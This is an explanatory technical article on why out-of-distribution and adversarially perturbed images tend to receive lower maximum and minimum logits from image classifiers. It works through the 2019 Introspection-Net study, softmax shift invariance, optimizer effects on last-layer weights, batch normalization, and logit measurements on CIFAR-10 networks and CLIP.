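# Why out-of-distribution and adversarial images get lower maximum and minimum logits from image classifiers

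## The observation and the two explanations first offered for it

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) compared the logits of ordinary handwritten digits with those of images that the same classifier got wrong, including random noise, photographs, and deliberately altered digits. The highest and lowest logits both tended to be lower for the misclassified images. The reason is not obvious, because the label depends only on the order of the logits, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves that order unchanged.

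### From image to probabilities

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the output of the one before into a new description of the image. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (CleverHans, 2019) explains that by the last layer, this description is abstract enough to yield a score for each class. The numbers that enter the last layer form the feature vector. Roughly, each number measures how strongly the image shows some pattern that the network learned in training. The last layer has a class weight vector for each class. To compute a class's score, called its logit, the layer multiplies the feature vector by that class's weight vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products, usually with a constant.

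Suppose a toy classifier has the classes "3", "8" and "1" and a feature vector of two activations, 3 and 1. The class weight vectors are (1.5, 1.5) for "3", (1, 1) for "8" and (0.5, −0.5) for "1", with no bias terms. The logits are then 6, 4 and 1, so the maximum is 6, the minimum is 1, and the predicted label is "3".

Most classifiers then apply one more function, softmax, which converts logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

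probability of class k = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

In the toy case, the probabilities are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. People commonly read the largest as the classifier's confidence. Lowering all three logits by 5, to 1, −1 and −4, would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Softmax also tends to give the predicted class a high probability whatever the image. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes this to the exponential in softmax, which grows so fast that a small increase in one logit changes the probabilities substantially. Given random noise, a digit classifier in the paper assigned its predicted class an average probability of 91%.

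### Unfamiliar images and attacked images

An in-distribution image comes from the same classes and source as the classifier's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a class or source absent from that data, such as a photograph of a frog given to a digit classifier. Because the digit classifier has no option to reject an image, it computes ten logits for the frog and returns a digit.

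An adversarial image starts out as an ordinary one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define it as an input that someone has modified very slightly with the intention of making a classifier misclassify it, often so slightly that a person notices nothing. Attacks differ in their goal, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, set out the usual distinction: an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one wrong class chosen in advance, the target class. Three attacks matter for the 2019 experiment:

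- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step and shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's loss (the negative logarithm of the true class's probability).
- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step many times at a smaller size and clips the result, so that no pixel ends up further than ε from where it began.
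- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that flips the label and stops just past the point where two classes tie.

Classifiers can assign very high softmax confidence to adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues changed pixels by up to ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made one digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of its test images. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

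### The 2019 experiment

Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by a layer that condenses their output into 128 activations. Batch normalization rescales these activations to produce the feature vector, from which the last layer computes ten logits. They trained the network for 30 epochs on digits they had slightly rotated, zoomed and shifted. It classified 99.65% of the test digits correctly.

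They then assembled eight abnormal sets. The network made few ordinary mistakes at that accuracy, so they created some by placing black patches of 7 by 7 pixels on test digits and keeping the images it then misclassified. Four sets were out-of-distribution: Gaussian noise, uniform noise, CIFAR-10's small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing. The last three sets held digits attacked with FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, and again included only images that the network misclassified.

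The first result is that correctly classified digits had higher mean logits (the average of an image's ten logits) than any of the eight abnormal sets. The comparison used 1,000 images from each set, and every difference was significant at p < 0.0001 in a t-test. With samples that large, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach that threshold. The mean logit also depends on the maximum. If the highest logit falls by 13 and the other nine don't change, the mean falls by 1.3.

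The maximum logits show how large the effect was, at least for the attacks:

| Images | Maximum logit |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified digits | 16.5 ± 5.0 |
| BIM | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| FGSM | 8.8 ± 2.6 |
| DeepFool | 3.4 ± 2.3 |

The ± values are probably standard deviations. If so, the values for DeepFool images hardly overlap with those for correctly classified digits, while the values for BIM images overlap with them considerably. DeepFool's lowest ranking fits its design, since it stops altering an image as soon as the predicted label changes.

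There is less evidence for the minimum logit. Aigrain and Detyniecki report that it behaved like the maximum and was lower for the attacked images, but their text gives no numbers. They plot minimum against maximum for 300 examples and five of the sets: correct digits, patched digits, Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 and FGSM. Correct digits tend to have higher values of both. This plot is also their only evidence on the maximum logit of unfamiliar images, and it leaves out uniform noise and Fashion-MNIST. For those two sets, the only support for the claim of lower scores is the mean logit.

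The experiment compared digits that the network classified correctly with only images that it got wrong. It included no attacked or patched digits that the network still classified correctly. Lower logits could therefore go with being unfamiliar, being attacked, or being misclassified, and the experiment cannot separate the three. Misclassification is a plausible explanation because the patched digits also had lower mean logits, even though they came from the same test set as the correct digits and nobody optimized them against the network.

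Aigrain and Detyniecki's 2019 paper also omits some settings that could affect its results. They ran their attacks with the CleverHans library. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) ask researchers to report the library version and the parameters of every attack. The 2019 paper gives neither ε nor the number of steps, so the strength of its FGSM and BIM attacks is unknown. It also gives no mean or spread for the noise images. For BIM, it cites an article by Chen and Jordan on a different attack, an early version of HopSkipJumpAttack that uses only the predicted labels. This is probably a citation error, since Papernot and colleagues list the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues among the library's attacks but do not list Chen and Jordan's.

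Finally, the maximum and minimum logits come from one network, trained once. Aigrain and Detyniecki also used a much larger network for CIFAR-10 photographs, but they published detection scores for it and no logit values.

### What the logits added to softmax

The experiment had a practical purpose, since a classifier in a hospital or a car should flag images on which its answer can't be trusted. The simplest way to do this is the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which flags an image if its largest softmax probability is low. Researchers usually measure such a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly drawn normal image gets a higher score than a randomly drawn abnormal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has 100%.

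With Aigrain and Detyniecki's MNIST network, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 24.1% on Gaussian noise, far worse than guessing. When a noise image was compared with a correctly classified digit, the noise image had the higher confidence about three times in four. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the correctly classified digits would also have accepted every noise image.

Their own detector, Introspection-Net, takes the ten logits as input instead of the probabilities. It has three layers of 128 neurons, and they trained it to output 1 for a correct classification and 0 for an incorrect one. Its AUROC on Gaussian noise was 100. The table gives the AUROC of both methods for both classifiers.

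| Abnormal set | MNIST classifier: softmax baseline | MNIST classifier: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10 classifier: softmax baseline | CIFAR-10 classifier: Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched images (errors) | 86.3 | 87.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| BIM | 76.0 | 95.8 | 14.4 | 97.9 |
| FGSM | 85.6 | 97.9 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| DeepFool | 98.1 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 89.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 99.9 |
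| Uniform noise | 21.2 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 99.9 |
| The other classifier's dataset | 98.4 | 99.9 | 92.6 | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.7 | 99.8 | 92.4 | 99.1 |

The noise rows for MNIST are the clearest sign that the level of the logits carries information separate from the gaps between them. In the scatterplot, the noise images had lower maximum logits than the correct digits, but softmax gave them higher confidence. Both can be true only if the logits were lower overall for noise, while the gap between the top logit and the rest was at least about as wide as for digits.

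That failure of softmax does not generalize. Hendrycks and Gimpel had run the same kind of test on their own MNIST classifier, a network of three fully connected layers, and their baseline scored 90 on Gaussian noise and 99 on uniform noise. The score of 24.1 is therefore specific to one network and one way of generating noise. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, the softmax baseline also did well on Gaussian noise, and it beat Introspection-Net on DeepFool images. Aigrain and Detyniecki explain the DeepFool result by noting that the top softmax probability for those images averaged only 54%, which was low enough to reveal the attack.

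Introspection-Net's scores also partly reflect its training data. For each classifier, Aigrain and Detyniecki trained it on 5,000 normal images and 700 from each of the eight abnormal sets, then tested it on other images from the same sets. It had therefore seen hundreds of examples of Gaussian noise, for instance, before it was tested on Gaussian noise. They list this dependence on abnormal examples as one of the method's main drawbacks and leave open whether a detector could work if trained only on the logits of normal images. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection* (2019) also cites an earlier evaluation by Carlini and Wagner, in which most detectors worked well until the attacker knew about them, and detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst. The attacks in the 2019 experiment targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

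A rough calculation from the published means and spreads suggests that the maximum logit alone would reach an AUROC of about 79 on BIM, 91 on FGSM and 99 on DeepFool, if the maximum logits in each set follow a normal distribution. The BIM figure is only slightly above the softmax baseline's 76.0 and well below Introspection-Net's 95.8. Most of the gain on BIM images must then have come from the other nine logits, or from how they combine with the maximum.

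### The two explanations

Aigrain and Detyniecki explain the low logits of unfamiliar images and of attacked images separately, in a few sentences each.

They find the result intuitive for unfamiliar images. The convolutional layers probably did not detect the patterns they had learned, "resulting in weakly activated feature maps, which in turn leads to lower logit values". (A feature map is the grid of activations that one learned pattern produces across the image.) On this account, a photograph of a frog contains few of the strokes and loops that make up digits, so little activation reaches the last layer and no class gets a high score.

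The attacked images surprised them more, because an attacked digit still looks like a digit and its strokes are still there. They suggest that an attack has to maximize the softmax value of a target class, and that it may be "easier to decrease logit values for the other classes" than to raise the target's own logit. In the toy classifier, the logits were 6 for "3", 4 for "8" and 1 for "1". An attack targeting "8" could raise that logit from 4 to 7, making 7 the maximum logit. It could also lower the logit of "3" from 6 to 3 and leave "8" at 4. Either way "8" wins by a margin of 1, but in the second case the maximum logit falls from 6 to 4. For the minimum logit to fall as well, the attack would have to lower the logit of "1", even though it was already well below the other two.

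Aigrain and Detyniecki offer both explanations as intuitions, with phrases such as "it is likely" and "one explanation might be", and test neither on its own. Testing the first would require measuring the activations that enter the last layer, but they report only the layer's outputs. For the second, they cite the lower maximum logits of the attacked images. This evidence is consistent with the explanation, but it comes from comparing one group of images with another. Testing whether an attack lowers the logits of competing classes more than it raises the target's would require comparing each class's logit for the same image before and after the attack.

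The second explanation also assumes a target class, and the three attacks do not obviously have one. Kurakin and colleagues point out that the basic forms of FGSM and BIM only make the true class less likely, without specifying which wrong class should replace it. According to Papernot and colleagues, DeepFool cannot target a specific class. Unless Aigrain and Detyniecki ran targeted versions of FGSM and BIM, which they do not mention, none of their attacks had a target class. A more natural explanation for an untargeted attack is that it lowers the true class's logit until another class has the highest one. That could account for a low maximum logit, but it does not explain why the lowest of the ten logits also falls.

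No separate explanation was offered for the patched digits. The first explanation extends to them fairly easily, because a black patch on MNIST's black background erases part of a stroke and, with it, some of the patterns the network could have detected.

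## How the last layer sets the level of the logits

Aigrain and Detyniecki suggested that unfamiliar images get low logits because they activate the learned features weakly. Whether weak activation lowers the logits depends on the last layer's weights, particularly the average of the class weight vectors, which the usual training loss does not determine.

### Mean and deviations

The last layer computes each logit as

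logit k = class weight vector k · feature vector + bias k

where the dot stands for the entry-by-entry product and sum. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, average this expression over all classes, which gives the mean logit the same form:

mean logit = average class weight vector · feature vector + average bias

Each logit is the mean logit plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero. In the toy classifier with the classes "3", "8" and "1", the class weight vectors were (1.5, 1.5), (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5). Their average is (1, 0.67), and its dot product with the feature vector (3, 1) is the mean logit, 3.67. The logits 6, 4 and 1 deviate from it by +2.33, +0.33 and −2.67.

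The maximum logit can therefore fall because the mean falls or because the largest deviation shrinks. Softmax responds only to the deviations. If m is the mean logit and d_k is the deviation of class k, then

exp(m + d_k) / sum of exp(m + d_j) = exp(m) exp(d_k) / (exp(m) × sum of exp(d_j)) = exp(d_k) / sum of exp(d_j)

The factor exp(m) cancels, which is why a common shift (the same amount added to every logit of an image) leaves the probabilities unchanged.

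The same argument applies to the weights. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that subtracting the average class weight vector from every class weight vector subtracts the same number from all of an image's logits, which changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. In the toy classifier, this turns the logits 6, 4 and 1 into 2.33, 0.33 and −2.67. Two classifiers can therefore give every image the same probabilities but different maximum and minimum logits.

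This matters for detectors of unfamiliar images. Some of them divide the logits by a large number T, such as 1,000, before applying softmax. Begon and Geurts show that with K classes, the predicted class then gets a probability of about

1/K + (logit of the predicted class − mean logit) / (T × K)

Such a detector ranks images by the largest deviation, so it can't detect a shift common to all the logits. A detector that uses the maximum logit itself responds to both the deviation and the shift.

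### Why training leaves the mean logit alone

Training usually reduces cross-entropy, the same loss that FGSM raises. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The probabilities and the y values both sum to 1, so the derivatives sum to zero. If the toy image is a "3", the derivatives are −0.124 for "3", 0.118 for "8" and 0.006 for "1". A small step against them raises the logit of "3" by as much as it lowers the other two combined.

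The gradient for a class weight vector is p_k − y_k times the feature vector. The feature vector is the same for all classes, so these gradients also sum to zero. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, subtracts the gradient times a fixed learning rate. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) show in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that each SGD step therefore leaves the sum of the class weight vectors unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the toy image raises the weight from the first feature to "3" by 0.0373, and lowers the weights to "8" and "1" by 0.0355 and 0.0018. The result also holds for SGD with momentum, which averages the gradients of successive steps.

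Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues reach the same rule from a more general argument in *Neural Mechanics* (2020). Adding the same number to all the weights that lead from one feature to the classes does not change the loss. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction, and gradient descent can't move the weights that way. They compare this to Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. In the last layer of a softmax classifier, the conserved quantity is the sum of each feature's weights over all classes.

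Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, breaks this conservation. Because the gradient of the loss doesn't change the sum, the sum decays exponentially toward zero, at a rate that doesn't depend on the images. Kunin and colleagues checked this by training VGG-16, a large image classifier, with SGD for 100 epochs on the Tiny ImageNet dataset. The weight sums in its last layer closely followed the predicted curves and decayed faster with stronger weight decay. With very high momentum, the sums oscillated, as the theory also predicts.

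Networks trained this way end up with an average class weight vector close to zero. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) report that, because they used small initial weights and constant weight decay, each feature's weights in their classifier summed to almost exactly zero across classes. They needed to know this to interpret individual weights, because a negative weight lowers a class relative to the others only if the weights center on zero.

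Begon and Geurts measured the average class weight vector and the average bias in three kinds of network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 450 epochs using SGD with momentum and weight decay. At their initial settings, the sum of the class weight vectors should halve about every four epochs. By the end of training, the average class weight vector had a length of about 0.000005 or less, and the average bias was even smaller, while the logit of the predicted class averaged between 10 and 14.

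In such a network, the mean logit is practically zero for every image, familiar or not, so the maximum logit can't be negative and the minimum can't be positive. If the maximum falls by 5, the other logits have to rise by 5 in total. The minimum can fall too, but only if the remaining logits rise enough in total to offset both drops.

### Optimizers that move the mean

Many networks are trained with RMSprop or Adam instead of plain SGD. These optimizers divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent magnitude, so weights with small gradients move about as much as weights with large ones.

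This breaks the rule about the sum. In the toy step, the gradients for the three weights from the first feature were −0.373, 0.355 and 0.018, which sum to zero. If each had kept that size for some time, dividing by the running estimate would turn them into about −1, 1 and 1. The optimizer would then raise the weight to "3" by about the learning rate and lower each of the other two by the same amount, so the sum would fall.

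Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proved for Adam that the sum generally drifts, and tested the cause in language models. A language model is also a softmax classifier, with a class for each of about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next. They trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters with ordinary Adam and with a variant, Coupled Adam, that gives all classes the same divisor in the last layer. The length of the average class weight vector grew to between 63% and 82% of the typical length of a single one with ordinary Adam, but stayed between 1% and 3% with Coupled Adam. When they trained the class weight vectors of the smallest model with SGD, it stayed at 1% to 2%. The two versions of Adam differed mainly in the divisor, so this is good evidence that the divisor causes the drift.

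The size of the drift probably doesn't carry over to a digit classifier. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk find that the divisors follow word frequencies. Some words are thousands of times more common than others, whereas the ten digits are about equally common in MNIST. Their models also used the same vectors to represent input words, which can add a further shift. The algebra still applies, since it requires only that the divisors differ between classes.

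Developers of large language models have to deal with this freedom because logits that grow too large can make training unstable. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes two remedies. One subtracts the average class weight vector from each class's weight vector after every training step, which keeps the mean logit at zero however long the feature vector is. The other, called z-loss, adds a penalty based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes that logarithm by the same constant, so the penalty responds to the level of the logits. But it doesn't pull all of them to zero, because, as *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out, any set of logits whose exponentials sum to 1 minimizes it.

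### Shrinking and shifting

Weak activation and a common shift affect the minimum logit differently. Suppose a classifier without biases gives an image the logits 9, −1 and −2. If every feature activation halves, every logit halves too. The table compares this with a common shift of −4 and with a change in the logits' deviations from an unchanged mean.

| Change | Logits | Maximum | Minimum | Mean | Highest probability |
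|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, −1, −2 | 9 | −2 | 2 | 99.99% |
| All activations halved | 4.5, −0.5, −1 | 4.5 | −1 | 1 | 98.9% |
| Common shift of −4 | 5, −5, −6 | 5 | −6 | −2 | 99.99% |
| Different deviations, same mean | 8, 1, −3 | 8 | −3 | 2 | 99.9% |

Halving the logits lowers a positive maximum but raises a negative minimum, because it moves every logit toward zero. Shrinkage lowers both only if all the logits are positive, as in the toy classifier, where 6, 4 and 1 would become 3, 2 and 0.5. If the minimum is negative, something other than shrinkage must lower it. The simplest possible explanation is that the same amount is subtracted from every logit, which is also the only change that leaves the probabilities the same.

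Shrinkage toward zero also reduces the highest probability, unless all the logits are equal. Shrinkage is therefore a poor explanation for the noise images in the 2019 experiment, which had lower maximum logits than correctly classified digits but usually higher softmax confidence.

When all activations entering the last layer fall to zero, the logits equal that layer's biases, and weaker activations move the logits part of the way there. Earlier layers have biases too. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, set the signal entering one of the final layers to zero and computed the output that the remaining constants produce. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, this output closely matched the best prediction one can make without seeing the image, which is the frequency of each class in the training data.

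For ten equally common classes, that prediction gives each class 10%, so the ten logits are equal. Their shared value can be any number, since ten logits of 5 give the same probabilities as ten logits of −5. Kang and colleagues note that many constant outputs are equally good under cross-entropy for this reason. If weak activation moves an image's logits toward a common value c, logits above c fall and logits below c rise. The maximum and minimum therefore both fall only if the minimum started above c.

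### The 2019 MNIST network

Aigrain and Detyniecki trained their digit classifier with RMSprop and mention no weight decay, so there is no reason to expect its class weight vectors to average to zero. Their measurements imply that the average was not zero, because the mean logit was higher for correct digits than for any of the eight abnormal sets. With a zero average, the mean logit would have equaled the average bias for every image.

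Aigrain and Detyniecki don't report the weights, so the size of the average is unknown. Some of it could come from the random initial weights. A rough calculation suggests that the default initialization in Keras, the software they used, would by itself give the mean logit a standard deviation of about 0.4 across images. That is small compared with the spread of 5.0 in the maximum logits of correct digits. RMSprop could have moved the average much further over the roughly 28,000 training steps, but the direction of that change is hard to predict. The toy step above lowered the weight sum. If that were typical, strongly activated features would lower the mean logit, and correct digits would probably have lower mean logits than unfamiliar images, the opposite of what they found.

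The network also has batch normalization between its last ReLU and its last layer. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature that finds nothing in the image has an activation of exactly zero. Batch normalization then subtracts the feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, both estimated during training. In its standard form, it also multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset:

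value entering the last layer = scale × (activation − average) / standard deviation + offset

If a feature has an average of 2, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, the last layer receives −2 when the feature is silent and 0 only when its activation is average. So an image that activated none of the 128 features would still give the last layer a fixed set of mostly non-zero numbers, which it would turn into ten fixed logits, the silent logits.

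After training, batch normalization only multiplies and adds constants, so the path from the ReLU activations to the logits is a weighted sum plus a constant. If all activations of an image fall to a fraction s of their former values, then

new logits = s × old logits + (1 − s) × silent logits

Weak activation therefore moves the logits toward the silent logits rather than toward zero. This follows from the architecture Aigrain and Detyniecki published, but they do not discuss it or report any measurement of the silent logits.

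Suppose the toy classifier's two features each have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. Activations of 5 and 3 then become the earlier feature vector (3, 1).

| Activations before normalization | Feature vector | Logits for "3", "8", "1" | Maximum | Minimum | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 3, 1 | 6, 4, 1 | 6 | 1 | 87.6% |
| 2.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 45.2% |
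| 0, 0 | −2, −2 | −6, −4, 0 | 0 | −6 | 98.0% |

With silent features, the maximum and minimum logits are both lower than for the original image, and the minimum is well below zero. Yet the classifier is more confident than before, and its label is now "1". The 2019 noise images showed the same combination, so weak activation could in principle explain them after all, if the real network's silent logits were low and unequal.

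Batch normalization cannot lower the mean logit by itself. If the class weight vectors and biases each averaged to zero across classes, the mean logit would be zero for any feature vector, including a silent image's. In the toy classifier, the mean logit falls from 3.67 to −3.33 only because the average class weight vector is nonzero, at (1, 0.67).

Kang and colleagues' results count against the idea that silent logits are very unequal. They repeated their analysis on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and found similar trends, and the network's constants again gave roughly the class frequencies. However, their MNIST network was smaller than the 2019 one, and they trained it with Adam and weight decay. Setting the 2019 network's 128 activations to zero and reading off the ten logits would easily settle the question for that network.

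## What happens to the logits on other datasets and models

In Aigrain and Detyniecki's digit classifier, the maximum, minimum and mean logits were all lower for unfamiliar images. The three don't have to fall together, because ordinary training doesn't constrain the mean. In most other classifiers that researchers have measured, the maximum logit is also lower for unfamiliar images, but the remaining logits are often higher.

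### A classifier trained on CIFAR-10

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measures the logits of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained with cross-entropy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, it reports the average maximum logit and the average of the non-predicted logits, which are the nine other than the maximum. The mean logit is one tenth of the first average plus nine tenths of the second.

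| Images | Maximum logit | Average non-predicted logit | Mean logit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 9.02 | −0.12 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 7.69 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs of other objects) | 7.19 | 0.57 | 1.23 |
| Textures (surfaces and patterns) | 5.54 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.51 | 0.84 | 1.31 |

The maximum logit fell on all four unfamiliar datasets, as it did in the digit classifier, but the mean logit rose. On SVHN, the maximum was 3.51 lower than on CIFAR-10, while the other nine logits together were 8.64 higher. If the average class weight vector had been zero, as it nearly was in the networks of Begon and Geurts, the two changes would have canceled out. This network's average class weight vector is therefore not zero, and it raised the mean instead of lowering it as in the digit classifier.

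The numbers fit the idea that weak activation moves all logits toward a common value. Under that model, the gap between the maximum and the other logits shrinks by some factor, which together with the two averages determines the common value. The gap shrinks to 80% of its original size for CIFAR-100, 72% for TinyImageNet and 51% for both Textures and SVHN, and the implied common values are 2.4, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8 respectively. These values could have differed more, so their closeness gives the model some support. But averages over whole datasets can't show that individual images follow the model, and other mechanisms could produce the same averages.

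### CLIP

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so to use it as a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish". One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for each text, and CLIP rescales all the vectors to length 1. The dot product of the image vector and a text vector is then their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. CLIP's logit for a class is this similarity multiplied by a constant, normally about 100, so a logit of 31 means a similarity of about 0.31.

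The texts in this test named the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are two versions of CLIP's image network, and ViT-L/14 is the larger one.

| CLIP version | Images | Maximum logit | Average non-predicted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (familiar) | 30.82 | 17.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 26.48 | 17.89 |
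| ViT-B/16 | SUN (scenes) | 26.71 | 17.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | Textures | 28.72 | 18.94 |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet (familiar) | 25.76 | 11.19 |
| ViT-L/14 | iNaturalist | 20.72 | 11.65 |
| ViT-L/14 | Textures | 23.85 | 13.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | 21.14 | 12.16 |

With 1,000 classes, one high logit barely affects the mean, so the mean logit was within 0.02 of the average non-predicted logit in every row. The mean logit was higher for all six sets of unfamiliar images.

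Because CLIP rescales every image vector to length 1, weak features alone can't give an image a low maximum logit. Its vector has to point away from all 1,000 text vectors. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of captioned images that probably included many plants and textures, so these images are out-of-distribution only because none of the 1,000 texts names what they show. A missing class name is apparently enough to lower the maximum logit, even when the network can recognize the object.

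### The minimum logit

The average non-predicted logit and the minimum logit can move in opposite directions. For example, if one image has non-predicted logits of 0, 0 and 0 and another has 3, 1 and −1, the second has a higher average (1 instead of 0) but a lower minimum (−1 instead of 0). So the measurements on CIFAR-10 and CLIP don't directly contradict the low minimum logits in the 2019 experiment.

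In the CIFAR-10 network, the minimum logit for familiar images must average −0.12 or less, because no image's minimum can exceed the average of its non-predicted logits. If all the logits for unfamiliar images really move toward a common value of about 2, their minimum logits should be higher than those of familiar images. This prediction is based on averages, and Liang and colleagues don't report the minimum logits needed to test it.

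They sorted each image's CLIP logits from highest to lowest and found that the logits of the least likely classes overlapped heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images. They attribute this overlap to classes unrelated to the image, such as most animals for a photograph of a truck, and treat those logits as noise. Their detection score leaves most of them out. This suggests that CLIP's minimum logit would be little help in telling whether an image is familiar.

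In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) obtained different results with classifiers trained on ImageNet. They too sorted each image's 1,000 logits from highest to lowest, then measured how well the logit at each rank separated ImageNet from iNaturalist. In ResNet-50d, a variant of ResNet-50, the logits at ranks 190, 350 and 900 separated the two groups about as well as the maximum did, while the second-highest logits of the two groups overlapped heavily. In Eva, a much larger transformer network, the logits at ranks 190 and 900 separated the groups well, but those at ranks 2 and 350 did not. Rank 900 is near the bottom of the list, although 100 logits are lower.

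Whether unfamiliar images had higher or lower non-predicted logits also depended on the model. Shijo and colleagues put the logits at every rank on the same scale, then compared two scores: the maximum logit plus the average of the other 999, and the maximum minus that average. Subtraction worked better for ResNet-50d, which implies that its non-predicted logits were higher for unfamiliar images, as in Liang and colleagues' measurements. For MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, addition worked better, which implies that the non-predicted logits tended to be lower for unfamiliar images, along with the maximum.

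MobileNetV3 has the same overall drop as the 2019 digit classifier, so the drop isn't unique to one small network. Accuracy doesn't explain why MobileNetV3 differs from ResNet-50d, since they classify 77.9% and 77.2% of ImageNet test images correctly. The last layer's free average may be the reason, but Shijo and colleagues didn't examine the weights. They took the networks from a public library, where training recipes vary, so their comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

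### Blended features

Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why unfamiliar images might have higher non-predicted logits. Their theorem covers a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1. It assumes that the feature vectors of familiar images follow a normal distribution around a center for each class, μ0 and μ1. An unfamiliar image's feature vector is assumed to be a blend of the two classes plus random noise:

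unfamiliar features = α × (class 1 features) + (1 − α) × (class 0 features) + β × noise

Here α is the share of class 1 in the blend, β sets the strength of the noise, and the noise averages zero. The last assumption is that training has succeeded, so the class 1 weight vector w1 gives class 1 images a higher average logit than class 0 images (w1 · μ1 > w1 · μ0).

For a familiar image of class 0, the average logit of class 1 is w1 · μ0. For an unfamiliar image, it is

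α × (w1 · μ1) + (1 − α) × (w1 · μ0)

because the noise averages out. This lies between w1 · μ0 and w1 · μ1, so it is higher than for the familiar image whenever α is between 0 and 1. Suppose class 0 images have average logits of 8 for class 0 and 0 for class 1, and class 1 images have the reverse. An equal blend gets 4 and 4. The logit of the wrong class has risen from 0 to 4, and the highest average logit has fallen from 8 to 4.

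The theorem proves less than the measurements show, because it only compares a fixed class's average logit on familiar and unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar image's non-predicted logit is the lower of its two logits, and which class that belongs to depends on the noise. Suppose the noise adds 6 to one logit of the equal blend and subtracts 6 from the other, with either class equally likely to gain. The logits are then 10 and −2, or −2 and 10. Each class still averages 4, as the theorem requires, but every unfamiliar image has a higher maximum and a lower minimum than the familiar ones. So with enough noise, unfamiliar images can have a higher maximum logit even when the theorem's assumptions hold.

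It also assumes that unfamiliar images look to the network like mixtures of known classes. This seems reasonable for a wolf given to a classifier that knows dogs and foxes, but less so for house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 measurements suggest that the explanation is incomplete. The mean logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so an even blend of the ten classes would have the same mean logit as CIFAR-10, 0.79, but all four unfamiliar datasets had mean logits above 1.1. Uneven blends could explain this if they favored classes with high mean logits, but Liang and colleagues don't report the mean logit of each class.

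### The maximum logit as a detector

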